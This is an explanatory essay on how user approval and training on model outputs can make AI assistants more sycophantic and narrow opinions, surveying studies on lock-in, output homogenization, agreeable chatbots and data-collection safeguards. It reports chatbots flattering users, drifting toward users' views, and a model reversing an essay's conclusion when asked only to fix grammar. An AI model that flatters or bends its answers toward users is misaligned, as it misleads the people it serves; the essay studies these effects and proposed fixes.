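Models also train on the outputs of other companies' models. Microsoft, for example, trained Orca on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treat such models as a network in which each trains on its own real data and on others' outputs. They show that the network stays stable if the share of synthetic data is small enough, and that the safe share depends on how the models are connected. A disturbance can grow as it travels around a loop of models that train on one another's outputs, even if no model trains on its own.

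Training on each other's outputs also makes models more alike. Suppose one company's own data would make its model agreeable 60% of the time, and another's 40%. If each company trains its model half on its own data and half on the other model's outputs, the models settle at about 53% and 47%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to less than 7. This happens without any selection by users, and the average level of agreement stays the same. But someone who leaves one assistant because it flatters too much will find less difference in the next. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that such differences are worth keeping because variety among models can slow the narrowing of ideas.

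### How well does the theory fit a chatbot?

The worked examples assume that each round starts where the last one ended. This is plausible on the text route, because the next model copies answers that the last one wrote. But if a company applies the same reward with β = 1 to a freshly pretrained model each time, the share of agreeable answers will stay at 60% in every generation instead of rising from 60% to 69% and then 77%. Few new models start completely fresh, though, because companies also fine-tune them on text from old models, as OpenAI did with the goblins. How fast a preference compounds may depend more on this reuse of text than on the number of thumbs-up ratings.

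The theorems also assume a model with unlimited capacity, which can raise the probability of one answer to one question without changing its other answers. Real models use the same weights for many questions, so the theory probably underestimates how widely agreement will spread. In small models, trained sycophancy carried over easily to new topics and prompts. The theory also overestimates how fast agreement will grow, since an ordinary round of fine-tuning may not reproduce the chosen answers exactly.

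Another assumption is that tastes stay fixed. Users who grow tired of praise would weaken the loop. If they preferred agreeable answers when half of the answers were agreeable, but became indifferent once 80% were, their share would stop rising at 80%. The complaints about ChatGPT in April 2025 suggest that some users change in this way. Users whose beliefs shift toward what the assistant tells them could strengthen the loop.

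The theory's least realistic assumption for ChatGPT is that users' approval is the only reward. OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically to flatter less, and reported that it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Under the theory, if each of the five major updates in the year after GPT-4o's launch had been one round of training on chosen answers only, the share of agreeable answers would have risen from half to 88% and kept rising.

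A reward for correctness is another weight in the formula. Suppose users favor the agreeable answer by 1.5 to 1 and the reward weights the frank one by 2 to 1. The frank answer then gains in every round, and after ten rounds the agreeable share has fallen from 50% to about 5%. If the reward weights the frank answer by only 1.2 to 1, the agreeable share still rises to 90% over the same ten rounds.

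The outcome therefore depends heavily on the quality of the correctness check. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied loops in which an outside verifier (a person or a better model) accepts or rejects each output before training. In one experiment, a model first trained on only 500 handwritten digits produced much clearer ones after 40 rounds of filtered retraining, while a copy retrained without the filter collapsed. For linear regression, they proved that the model eventually converges to the verifier's own estimate, including any errors in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to.

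The verifier for arithmetic can be a program that makes no mistakes, but for Ruth's budget it would probably be another language model. If that model tends to accept hopeful assumptions, the assistant will too after enough rounds of training.

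## Do users' opinions grow more alike?

Nobody has shown that chatbots are making their users' opinions more alike. Fairly good evidence suggests that models give similar answers and that people who write with AI write in similar styles, but there is much less evidence that people's beliefs are becoming similar. In experiments, ordinary chatbots have mostly changed opinions a little or not at all. Agreeable chatbots have pushed users' opinions further apart, but mainly when researchers instructed the chatbots to agree with users.

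### Three kinds of variety

A researcher could measure the variety in one model's answers by asking it fifty times whether rent control works. Polling fifty of the model's users on the same question would measure the variety in users' views, and asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would measure the variety across companies' models.

These quantities can move in different directions, and personalization makes this likely. In the earlier example, the assistant agrees with each of two neighbors who hold opposing views on rent control. Its answers become more varied, and a poll would show plenty of disagreement, but each neighbor has heard only their own side.

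Variety across companies also matters because Ruth, the baker, can't get a second opinion by switching assistants if they all give her the same answer.

### How a shared assistant could lock in a mistake

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) offer the most developed theory of link 4 in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They define lock-in as a belief becoming dominant and staying dominant even when the evidence is against it. They argue that this can happen when an assistant and its users learn from each other and neither accounts for its own influence on what the other says.

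In the model, one assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a noisy measurement. The assistant also looks at the users' current beliefs and gives each one a weight λ₁. Users don't talk to each other, but each looks at the assistant's belief and gives it a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it.

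The mistake is double counting. Ruth tells the assistant what she thinks, the assistant mixes her view into its own, and she then treats its answer as independent support. If all users are equally confident, we can follow one user's confidence over two rounds:

new confidence = confidence from measurements + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × old confidence

If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while evidence from the measurements accumulates only at a steady rate. The echo amplifies early errors until new evidence has little effect. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then settles on a false value with probability 1. They also ran 15 simulations at 0.9, which all approached the truth, and 15 at 1.1, which all settled on a wrong value.

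The condition looks easy to meet. With one assistant and 100 users, the group would lock in at weights just above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At such weights, everyone discounts everyone else's confidence by almost nine-tenths.

But this depends on the assistant adding up its users' confidence. If it averaged their views instead, each user's weight would be 1/(N − 1), the number of users would cancel out, and lock-in would require λ₂ above 1, meaning that users would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, saying that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, so a very large N doesn't guarantee lock-in.

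"False" also has a narrow meaning here. The locked-in value is a weighted average of many people's early measurements, so it may be quite close to the truth if their errors are independent. The group's main error is being far too certain. The result is more worrying when people start out with the same misconception, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error.

Qiu and colleagues point out that fitting an assistant to each user replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and that lock-in remains possible in each. With one user and one assistant, however, lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ > 1, which is a much stricter condition than 0.1 each. Under their model, it would therefore take a very trusting user or a very compliant assistant.

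### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated 100 people with differing views on a topic from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an "authority" that the simulated people treated as an expert, although its beliefs came from them. In each round, the authority summarized the group's views, and the simulated people revised their own. Another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

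On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions were initially split into two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

This is weak evidence about people. One model played every role, so the drift may reflect its own leanings or its tendency to agree with an expert. "Extreme" is also relative, because the researchers set the ends of the scale using stances in the belief statements themselves. One agent ended up believing that population decline, "if well-managed", benefits future generations, which is not a radical position.

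### What people asked ChatGPT about

The third part of the paper uses real conversations from WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site that mirrored ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the root. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

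To measure variety, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. The smaller these branches tend to be, the more closely related the things people are discussing.

In the researchers' first test, the variety of value-laden concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Both trends are statistically significant, so this part of the evidence is mixed.

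They then looked at the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a GPT model. If newer versions had learned from users' recent conversations, and if that narrows what people discuss, the trend should bend downward at each switch. It did so all three times on the main measure, but results on other measures were less consistent. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, one of them pointed slightly upward.

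Finally, they followed individuals among the heaviest 1% of users, controlling for language, date and how much each person used the site. All six estimates linked version changes to less variety, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure, based on 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07.

Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence. They say they don't know why variety dropped at the switches and couldn't rule out every other cause. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations. They assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

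A more basic problem is that the measure tracks topics rather than opinions. Two people who argue opposite sides of abortion mention nearly the same concepts and would count as similar. A person who asks about abortion one day and tax the next would count as varied, even if the assistant agreed with them both times. The WildChat analysis is therefore some evidence of what people bring to a chatbot, but it isn't evidence of whether they think alike.

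### Do different models give the same answers?

Similarity between models' answers is easier to measure than similarity between users' opinions. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real open-ended requests and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar two answers were. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1.

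In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that models repeat themselves but argue that similarity scores exaggerate how much. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one of the original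 tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, so some of the sameness is real, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

A larger gap is that neither team had human answers to the same requests. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and human writers might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the crowdworkers' answers, so they didn't use them. Anyone collecting new human writing as reference data will have the same problem.

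In college admissions essays, at least, people were more varied than GPT-4. Moon and colleagues studied 2,200 essays in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) and found that each additional essay by a person added more new ideas than each additional one by GPT-4.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the answers clearly more varied, both within each model and across all of them. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. A personality preset works much like this instruction, so the model's answers across all users may become more varied if users choose different presets. However, the poet instruction explicitly ruled out clichés, and an instruction to be friendly may not have the same effect.

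### Does writing with AI make people's texts more alike?

When people write with a model, their text picks up some of the uniformity of the model's output. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who received a story idea from a model wrote stories that resembled each other more than stories by people who worked alone did. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalyzed the 293 stories with three other similarity measures and found the effect with each.

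Style seems to converge more than substance does. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which language models made writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content intact. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that the code in entries to contests on the data-science site Kaggle has become more alike in its literal wording since 2019, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches have. More contestants now start their random number generators from 42, a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and models have apparently learned to use it and spread it.

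Using a model may also change the positions people take in their writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. People who had the model write much of the text produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but people chose how much to use the model. Those with no firm view may have been more willing to let it write, in which case it didn't make them neutral. The study also classified only the essays, so it doesn't show that the writers' beliefs changed.

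A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of self-selection. They had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The models made large changes, all in roughly the same direction, even when told to fix only the grammar, whereas students who had revised their own essays made small changes in many directions. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Asked to correct the grammar, a Claude model reversed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, though the revised essay still argued that America wasn't ready for the cars.

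If these effects were strong outside the laboratory, public discussion should have become more uniform after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An earlier study by Liu found such a change among conservatives on Reddit, but Liu and Shu later checked it against six million comments and traced most of it to comment length. The study's similarity score rises with length. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so the score fell for years and leveled off just as ChatGPT appeared. Replacing every comment with a random one of the same length reproduced 81% of the effect.

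When text length is taken into account, neither conservatives nor liberals became more uniform in their writing after ChatGPT's release. The two groups' writing did become much more like each other's, but this happened between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, an apparent rise in similarity on technical forums also disappeared once length was taken into account. These results cover everyone who posts, and only some of them use chatbots, so a modest effect on chatbot users could be hidden. Still, Liu and Shu found 12 studies that track similarity over time, and none that they could verify corrects the similarity score itself for length. Claims of growing similarity deserve some suspicion until someone repeats the findings with a better measure.

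### One shared opinion or many private echoes?

If millions of people consult a few similar models, their opinions may converge on whatever those models tend to say. But if each assistant agrees with its own user, people's opinions may stay the same or diverge, and people may grow more confident in them.

A simple calculation shows when to expect each. Put opinions on a scale, and let c be the answer the assistant gives to someone it knows nothing about. For a user with opinion x, it shifts toward the user and answers c + s(x − c), where s measures how far it follows them. After the conversation, the user moves a fraction k of the way toward the answer. The gap between any two users is then multiplied by

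1 − k(1 − s)

If the assistant tells everyone the same thing, s is 0 and the gap between users' opinions shrinks. If it moves its answer halfway toward each user's opinion, the gap still shrinks, but more slowly. If s is 1, the assistant repeats each user's opinion and the gap doesn't change, though users may become more certain. Opinions move apart only if s is greater than 1, meaning the assistant takes a stronger position than the user did.

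If k were 0.1 (an invented figure), ten conversations would reduce the gap to 35% of its original size when s is 0 and to 60% when s is 0.5, but widen it to 163% when s is 1.5. So an assistant can be sycophantic about opinions and still bring its users closer together, as long as it moves only part of the way toward each user's position.

There is good evidence that s is above 0. *AI Pandering* (2026) had models pose as users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots still moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and they recommended different news sources to users on different sides.

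Real people have the same effect on chatbots. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some read a statement opposing their view. Others debated for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o instructed to oppose them, and in half of these debates the model also had details about the person's background and opinions. The table shows how far each side moved, on average, on a five-point scale.

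| Condition | Change in people's opinions | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

In the study, talking to a chatbot did not detectably change people's opinions more than reading a statement did. Instead, the chatbot's position moved toward the user's. It usually ended up near the middle of the scale rather than on the user's side, and participants underestimated how far it had moved. Personalization seemed to make it move more. Six people with the personalized chatbot swapped sides with it, compared with one in the standard group, but those numbers are too small to show much.

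In these debates, the chatbot's change in position lasted only until the conversation ended. If a company trained a model on such conversations, pooling all users' approval ratings would mainly change c, the answer that all users share, while keeping each user's profile attached to their ratings could raise s. The same ratings could therefore make users' opinions more or less alike, depending on whether the company keeps the profiles.

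### Do agreeable chatbots make views more extreme?

The instructions given to a chatbot can change how it affects users' opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. Short conversations with a chatbot told to validate the user made opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot told to challenge the user made them less so. Participants also considered the validating chatbot unbiased.

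Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that the third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of facts. Some chatbots agreed without giving any information, and others supplied facts about the topic. One-sided facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme, while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is mildly reassuring about friendly presets, since a warm tone alone may do little to change a person's politics, but a preset that also affects which facts the assistant selects could have a larger effect.

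*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that a standard chatbot with no special instructions, also included in the first two experiments, had no effect on political attitudes.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best test of ordinary sycophancy so far. In it, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and which policies to support. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

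The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The instructed chatbot, which was about twice as biased in which arguments it raised, weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people apart.

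This probably happens because people already know the arguments for their own side. A chatbot that gives five of those and three from the other side flatters them, but it also tells them three things they may not have considered. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate, so some of this convergence is learning. A person's vote or religion may be harder to change than an investment choice.

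Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. The chatbot in their study was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. An escalating feedback loop should have made newer models more sycophantic, though companies' efforts to reduce flattery could have hidden this effect.

Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, also suggests that s is below 1. Burn-Murdoch found that the most widely used chatbots all nudge people away from extreme positions. According to Hvylya's summary, this holds even when a chatbot knows the user's politics. This does not necessarily conflict with *AI Pandering*, because a chatbot can move toward a hardliner's position and still be more moderate than they are.

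However, Grok pulls toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pull toward the center-left. If people choose an assistant that suits their politics, each assistant could make its own users more alike while the groups stay apart.

Other results favor neither prediction. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of people who discussed U.S. political issues with a model said it had changed their views, but the gap between the parties' views stayed the same, whereas it had shrunk when people deliberated with each other. The effects on users' beliefs were very similar across models.

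The evidence that chatbots reinforce each user's own views is stronger for certainty than for opinions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot made people more confident and less likely to find the rule, about as much as a chatbot told to confirm their guesses did. Users like these could each be wrongly sure of a different belief, and a measure of how varied their beliefs are would not detect the problem.

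Feelings between political groups can also change separately from opinions. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbots that defied partisan stereotypes reduced hostility without changing anyone's political positions, though people were less satisfied with these chatbots and less keen to talk to them again. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that models soften exchanges between opponents but strengthen agreement among allies, and that most political talk online is among allies. It compares discussion before and after ChatGPT's launch, and the Reddit case shows how easily other changes at the time can be mistaken for effects of AI.

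### What the older debate about recommendations suggests

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether recommender systems, which choose what people see on sites like YouTube and Facebook, trap users in echo chambers. Qiu and colleagues list randomized trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, and others that found the opposite. Systematic reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion. A quick answer for chatbots is unlikely, because they are newer and people use them in private.

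The comparison between recommenders and chatbots is also imperfect. A recommender chooses separately for each user among things other people have made. A chatbot writes its own answers, and companies train it mostly on the combined preferences of all users, so a single shared opinion is more plausible with chatbots than with video feeds. Memory and profiles make chatbots more like recommenders by tailoring answers to each user.

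Most of the experiments on people lasted one sitting, and none of them trained a new model on the people whose opinions had changed. Qiu and colleagues think that AI companies are best placed to test this properly, because they can randomize what users get and follow them for months. A company could switch memory on for a random half of its new users and later poll both halves on the same questions. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers before the user sees them.

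## Which safeguards in data collection could break the loop?

Several safeguards could weaken the loop, but nobody has shown that any of them stops flattery from building up over successive versions of a real assistant. The most promising is to ask people to rate an answer after they know how it worked out. In one experiment, people regretted their decisions much less often when their shopping assistant had learned from simulated ratings of this kind, and they liked it about as much at the time. Most of the other safeguards are supported only by small studies, theory or common sense.

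The table lists the main safeguards by the link they would cut.

| Safeguard | Link | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings for tone and correctness | 1 | Small field study, no training test |
| Representative raters and more varied answers | 1 | Training tests on values, none on flattery |
| Ratings after the outcome | 1 | Experiment with 200 people |
| Preset and profile labels | 2 | One real investigation, small-model experiments |
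| Weighting and random assignment | 2 | Standard statistics, no test on flattery |
| Reweighting by validity of the user's claim | 3 | Proposal |
| Filtering of training data | 3 | Company practice, mixed results |
| Less weight on approval | 3 | Live test at Meta, no sycophancy measure |
| Minimum helpfulness score | 3 | Proposal |
| Reference data and several preferences | 3 | Proofs, small-model experiments |
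| Release tests | 3 | Company practice |
| Withholding profiles from factual questions | 4 | Proposal |

### Rating tone and correctness separately

A company could replace the single thumbs-up with two questions. It could ask Ruth, the baker with the flawed budget, whether she liked how the assistant spoke to her and whether its answer was right, then use her reply to the first question only to train tone.

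Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried something similar with a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation for usefulness, clarity, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. When eight participants reconsidered their conversations later, their ratings of trust and relevance changed most, which a single thumbs-up could not have shown.

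Ruth is a poor judge of correctness here, though, because she shares the assumption that makes the budget wrong. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called an affirming chatbot "objective" would presumably have marked its answers correct too. The second rating should therefore come from someone who can check the answer, such as an accountant, or from a program when the question allows it. Meta divided the work roughly this way in its experiment with hearts, where expert annotators judged helpfulness and safety. Expert checking costs money, and it means more strangers read users' chats.

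Companies also need to distinguish a user's verdict on the AI's work from mere politeness. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small Qwen models did 30 tasks per simulated day for an artificial user and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In the shopping tasks, one of the judges was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version of this judge counted attempts as successes when the user had politely given up, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training on those attempts. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and skipped the attempt if not.

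For two weeks, four of the five runs with the stricter judge stayed close to runs trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, their performance had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work, although their lessons were still clean. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a scarcity of lessons. A company that discards every ambiguous thank-you will have less to learn from, and what remains may cover only some of its users' needs.

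### Whom to ask

A company can also recruit raters instead of relying on users who choose to press a feedback button. Community Alignment, the dataset with the weakest preference for agreeable answers in Meta's audit, was collected from recruited raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset.

In a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, participants chose among answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, they almost always expressed secular values and emphasized personal autonomy, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

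Raters can only choose among the answers they see, and developers usually draw each answer independently from a model. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included one with traditional values. Someone who wants a religious reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" may have to pick the least bad of four secular ones, and that choice will count in the data as a preference for a secular reply.

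The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by telling one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer stressing economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%.

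They then checked whether a model could learn a value from each kind of answer set. GPT-4o picked the answer that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. Models trained on independently drawn answers beat the originals only about as often as chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated answers from a single model won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, so the test shows that varied answers made the preference learnable, but not that real users would be happier.

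Community Alignment collected choices among four answers from 3,603 paid raters. In the first turn of each conversation, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, received training and had to pass attention checks. The researchers also built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 raters in all. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree as well as which answer won.

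The evidence that this reduces flattery is indirect. Community Alignment differs from the other collections in its raters, topics and answers, so we can't attribute its small preference for agreement to any one of these differences. The sampling also varied the answers' values rather than their frankness, and even a representative panel can't choose the warning if all four replies praise Ruth's budget. A company could adapt the sampling by having a model write one reply that accepts her first-week figure, one that questions it warmly and one that questions it bluntly.

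Representative raters would not help if most people liked flattery, because they would only give the company a more accurate measurement of a preference it shouldn't train on.

### Asking after the outcome is known

Ruth can judge the assistant's advice much better once the second shop has been open for a month. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on the user's prediction of how things will go, which the assistant has just influenced. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for raising expectations. Later ratings remove much of that incentive, because the user can compare the prediction with the result.

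Waiting for real results is slow and would mean letting people come to harm to collect data, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results. A language model plays out what the user does next and what happens, and an evaluator sees this before rating the conversation. The simulation of the outcome leaves out the assistant's claims, so even if the simulator is somewhat wrong about the world, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating and can't bias the outcome in its own favor.

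The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A larger Llama model simulated the customers and supplied the ratings. Then 200 real people each shopped with one of the assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. Afterward, those who bought a product learned whether it met their requirement.

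| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

(A purchase that failed the requirement counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable product as 1.)

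A company that compared the two assistants by satisfaction at the end of the chat would have found no meaningful difference. This is good evidence that immediate approval can miss most of what users care about. The effect on sycophancy was less impressive. On a general sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on later ratings scored 0.667.

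Shopping for a television is also an unusually easy case because it has one requirement and a quick answer. Ruth's shop could fail because the council closes the road, or do well despite a bad budget. A simulator would have to predict the demand for bread, and if it used her hopeful assumptions, it would reward hopeful advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage decisions will need more elaborate simulations.

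Gebreegziabher and colleagues instead ask real users to reconsider their ratings. After someone has asked a chatbot about a trip, for example, their extension detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation, and asks whether the person would now rate the conversation differently. In two weeks it recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. Trust ratings changed at follow-up (p = 0.045), mostly downward. Participants attributed this to checking other sources or looking at their options again. With only eight people and several kinds of rating, the result could easily be chance.

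The method also requires the extension to monitor users' browsing and email to determine when to request a second rating. The extension keeps the browsing history on their computer unless they agree to share a particular period, but even so, few people would accept such monitoring from a chatbot company. Conversations with no detectable consequence never get a second rating.

Some failures stay hidden however long the company waits. In Kongsilp's simulated customer service, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The judge that selected lessons from their reactions read those reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it selected came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Kongsilp concludes that learning from users worked only when they could see the outcome. A company could therefore ignore users' verdicts on questions they can't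 check.

### Recording the preset and correcting for who votes

The easiest safeguard for link 2 is to keep the user's preset attached to every rating and saved reply. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to the "Nerdy" preset only because it could compare replies with and without that preset. The label also lets a reward model learn to score warm replies higher for users who asked for warmth, rather than for everyone.

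The same goes for a memory profile, but that label is more sensitive because it puts personal details into training data. Recording only that a profile was present would be safer for the user and enough for an audit, but it would not give the model enough information to explain why the answer was so agreeable. Labels also don't completely stop sycophancy from spreading. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it often appeared under prompts that were absent from training.

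A company should also treat the choice of Friendly as a request about tone. If a third of users pick it, the company has learned that they want that tone, but not whether they want their budgets praised.

With labels, a company can also correct for groups that rate replies more often. Suppose a warm preset and the default have the same number of users, and each group receives 10,000 replies. If the warm group rates 3% of its replies and the default group rates 1%, the company gets 300 ratings from the warm group and 100 from the default group. Half of the users have then supplied 75% of the ratings.

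To correct this, the company gives each rating a weight equal to 1 divided by its group's rating rate:

warm group: 300 × 1/0.03 = 10,000

default group: 100 × 1/0.01 = 10,000

Each group now has 50% of the total weight. If the warm group prefers the warmer of two replies 80% of the time and the default group 40% of the time, the overall preference for warmth falls from 70% in the raw data to 60%, the true average, after weighting. A company needs only the totals for each preset to do this calculation, not the identity of anyone who gave a rating. Weighting loses some precision, as the 400 weighted ratings carry about as much information as 300 unweighted ones.

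Weighting relies on raters resembling the silent users of the same preset. If only the irritated default users rate, tripling their weight could make the data worse. Weighting also doesn't change how hard the company trains, and the correction matters far more under gentle training. For a model that starts out warm half the time, correcting a 70% preference for warmth to 60% lowers the share of warm replies from almost 100% to 98% when β = 0.1, but from 70% to 60% when β = 1.

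Random assignment solves a different problem, which is that users with different presets see different replies. In the earlier hypothetical example, Friendly users saw mostly warm replies and approved of 90% of them, while everyone else saw mostly plain ones and approved of 80%, so warmth looked better. Suppose the company now ignores the preset for a small random sample of replies. It finds that other users approve of only 60% of warm replies, and that Friendly users approve of 80% of plain ones. If the two groups are equal in size, plain replies do better overall, with 80% approval against 75% for warm ones.

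Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the three models in Meta's hearts experiment, so the differences in hearts came from the models rather than from who had chosen them. But people gave few hearts, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and random assignment did not make those people typical of all users. To get ratings from typical users, a company would have to pick conversations at random, ask for a rating, and get most people to answer.

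### Before and during training

Developers can also examine preference data before training on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend in their audit that developers sort the comparisons by topic, by whether the user's claim was valid, and by how open the user seemed to disagreement, then adjust how much each group counts.

Suppose users are right in 80% of comparisons, and raters prefer agreement in 60% of those. In the other 20%, users are wrong, and raters prefer agreement only 40% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 56% of all comparisons, so a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn to reward it. If the developer gives the two groups equal total weight, the weighted preference for agreement falls to 50%, and agreement no longer has a general advantage.

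Reweighting works only if raters prefer correction when the user is wrong. In Chatbot Arena, voters favored agreement with invalid moral claims even more than agreement with valid factual ones, so giving those comparisons more weight would train the model to flatter more. The developer would need new ratings from people who can judge the claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on reweighted data, so the remedy remains a proposal. An audit of this kind would also miss the effect that Blank and colleagues found, in which a model picked up sycophancy from preferred answers that were no more agreeable than the rejected ones.

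Filtering removes bad examples. After tracing the source of goblin references in its models' responses, OpenAI dropped the reward that favored them and removed examples with creature words from its training data. It had to filter selectively because most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The fix came too late for GPT-5.5. Flattery is harder to filter because praise, such as calling a plan "brilliant", is sometimes accurate.

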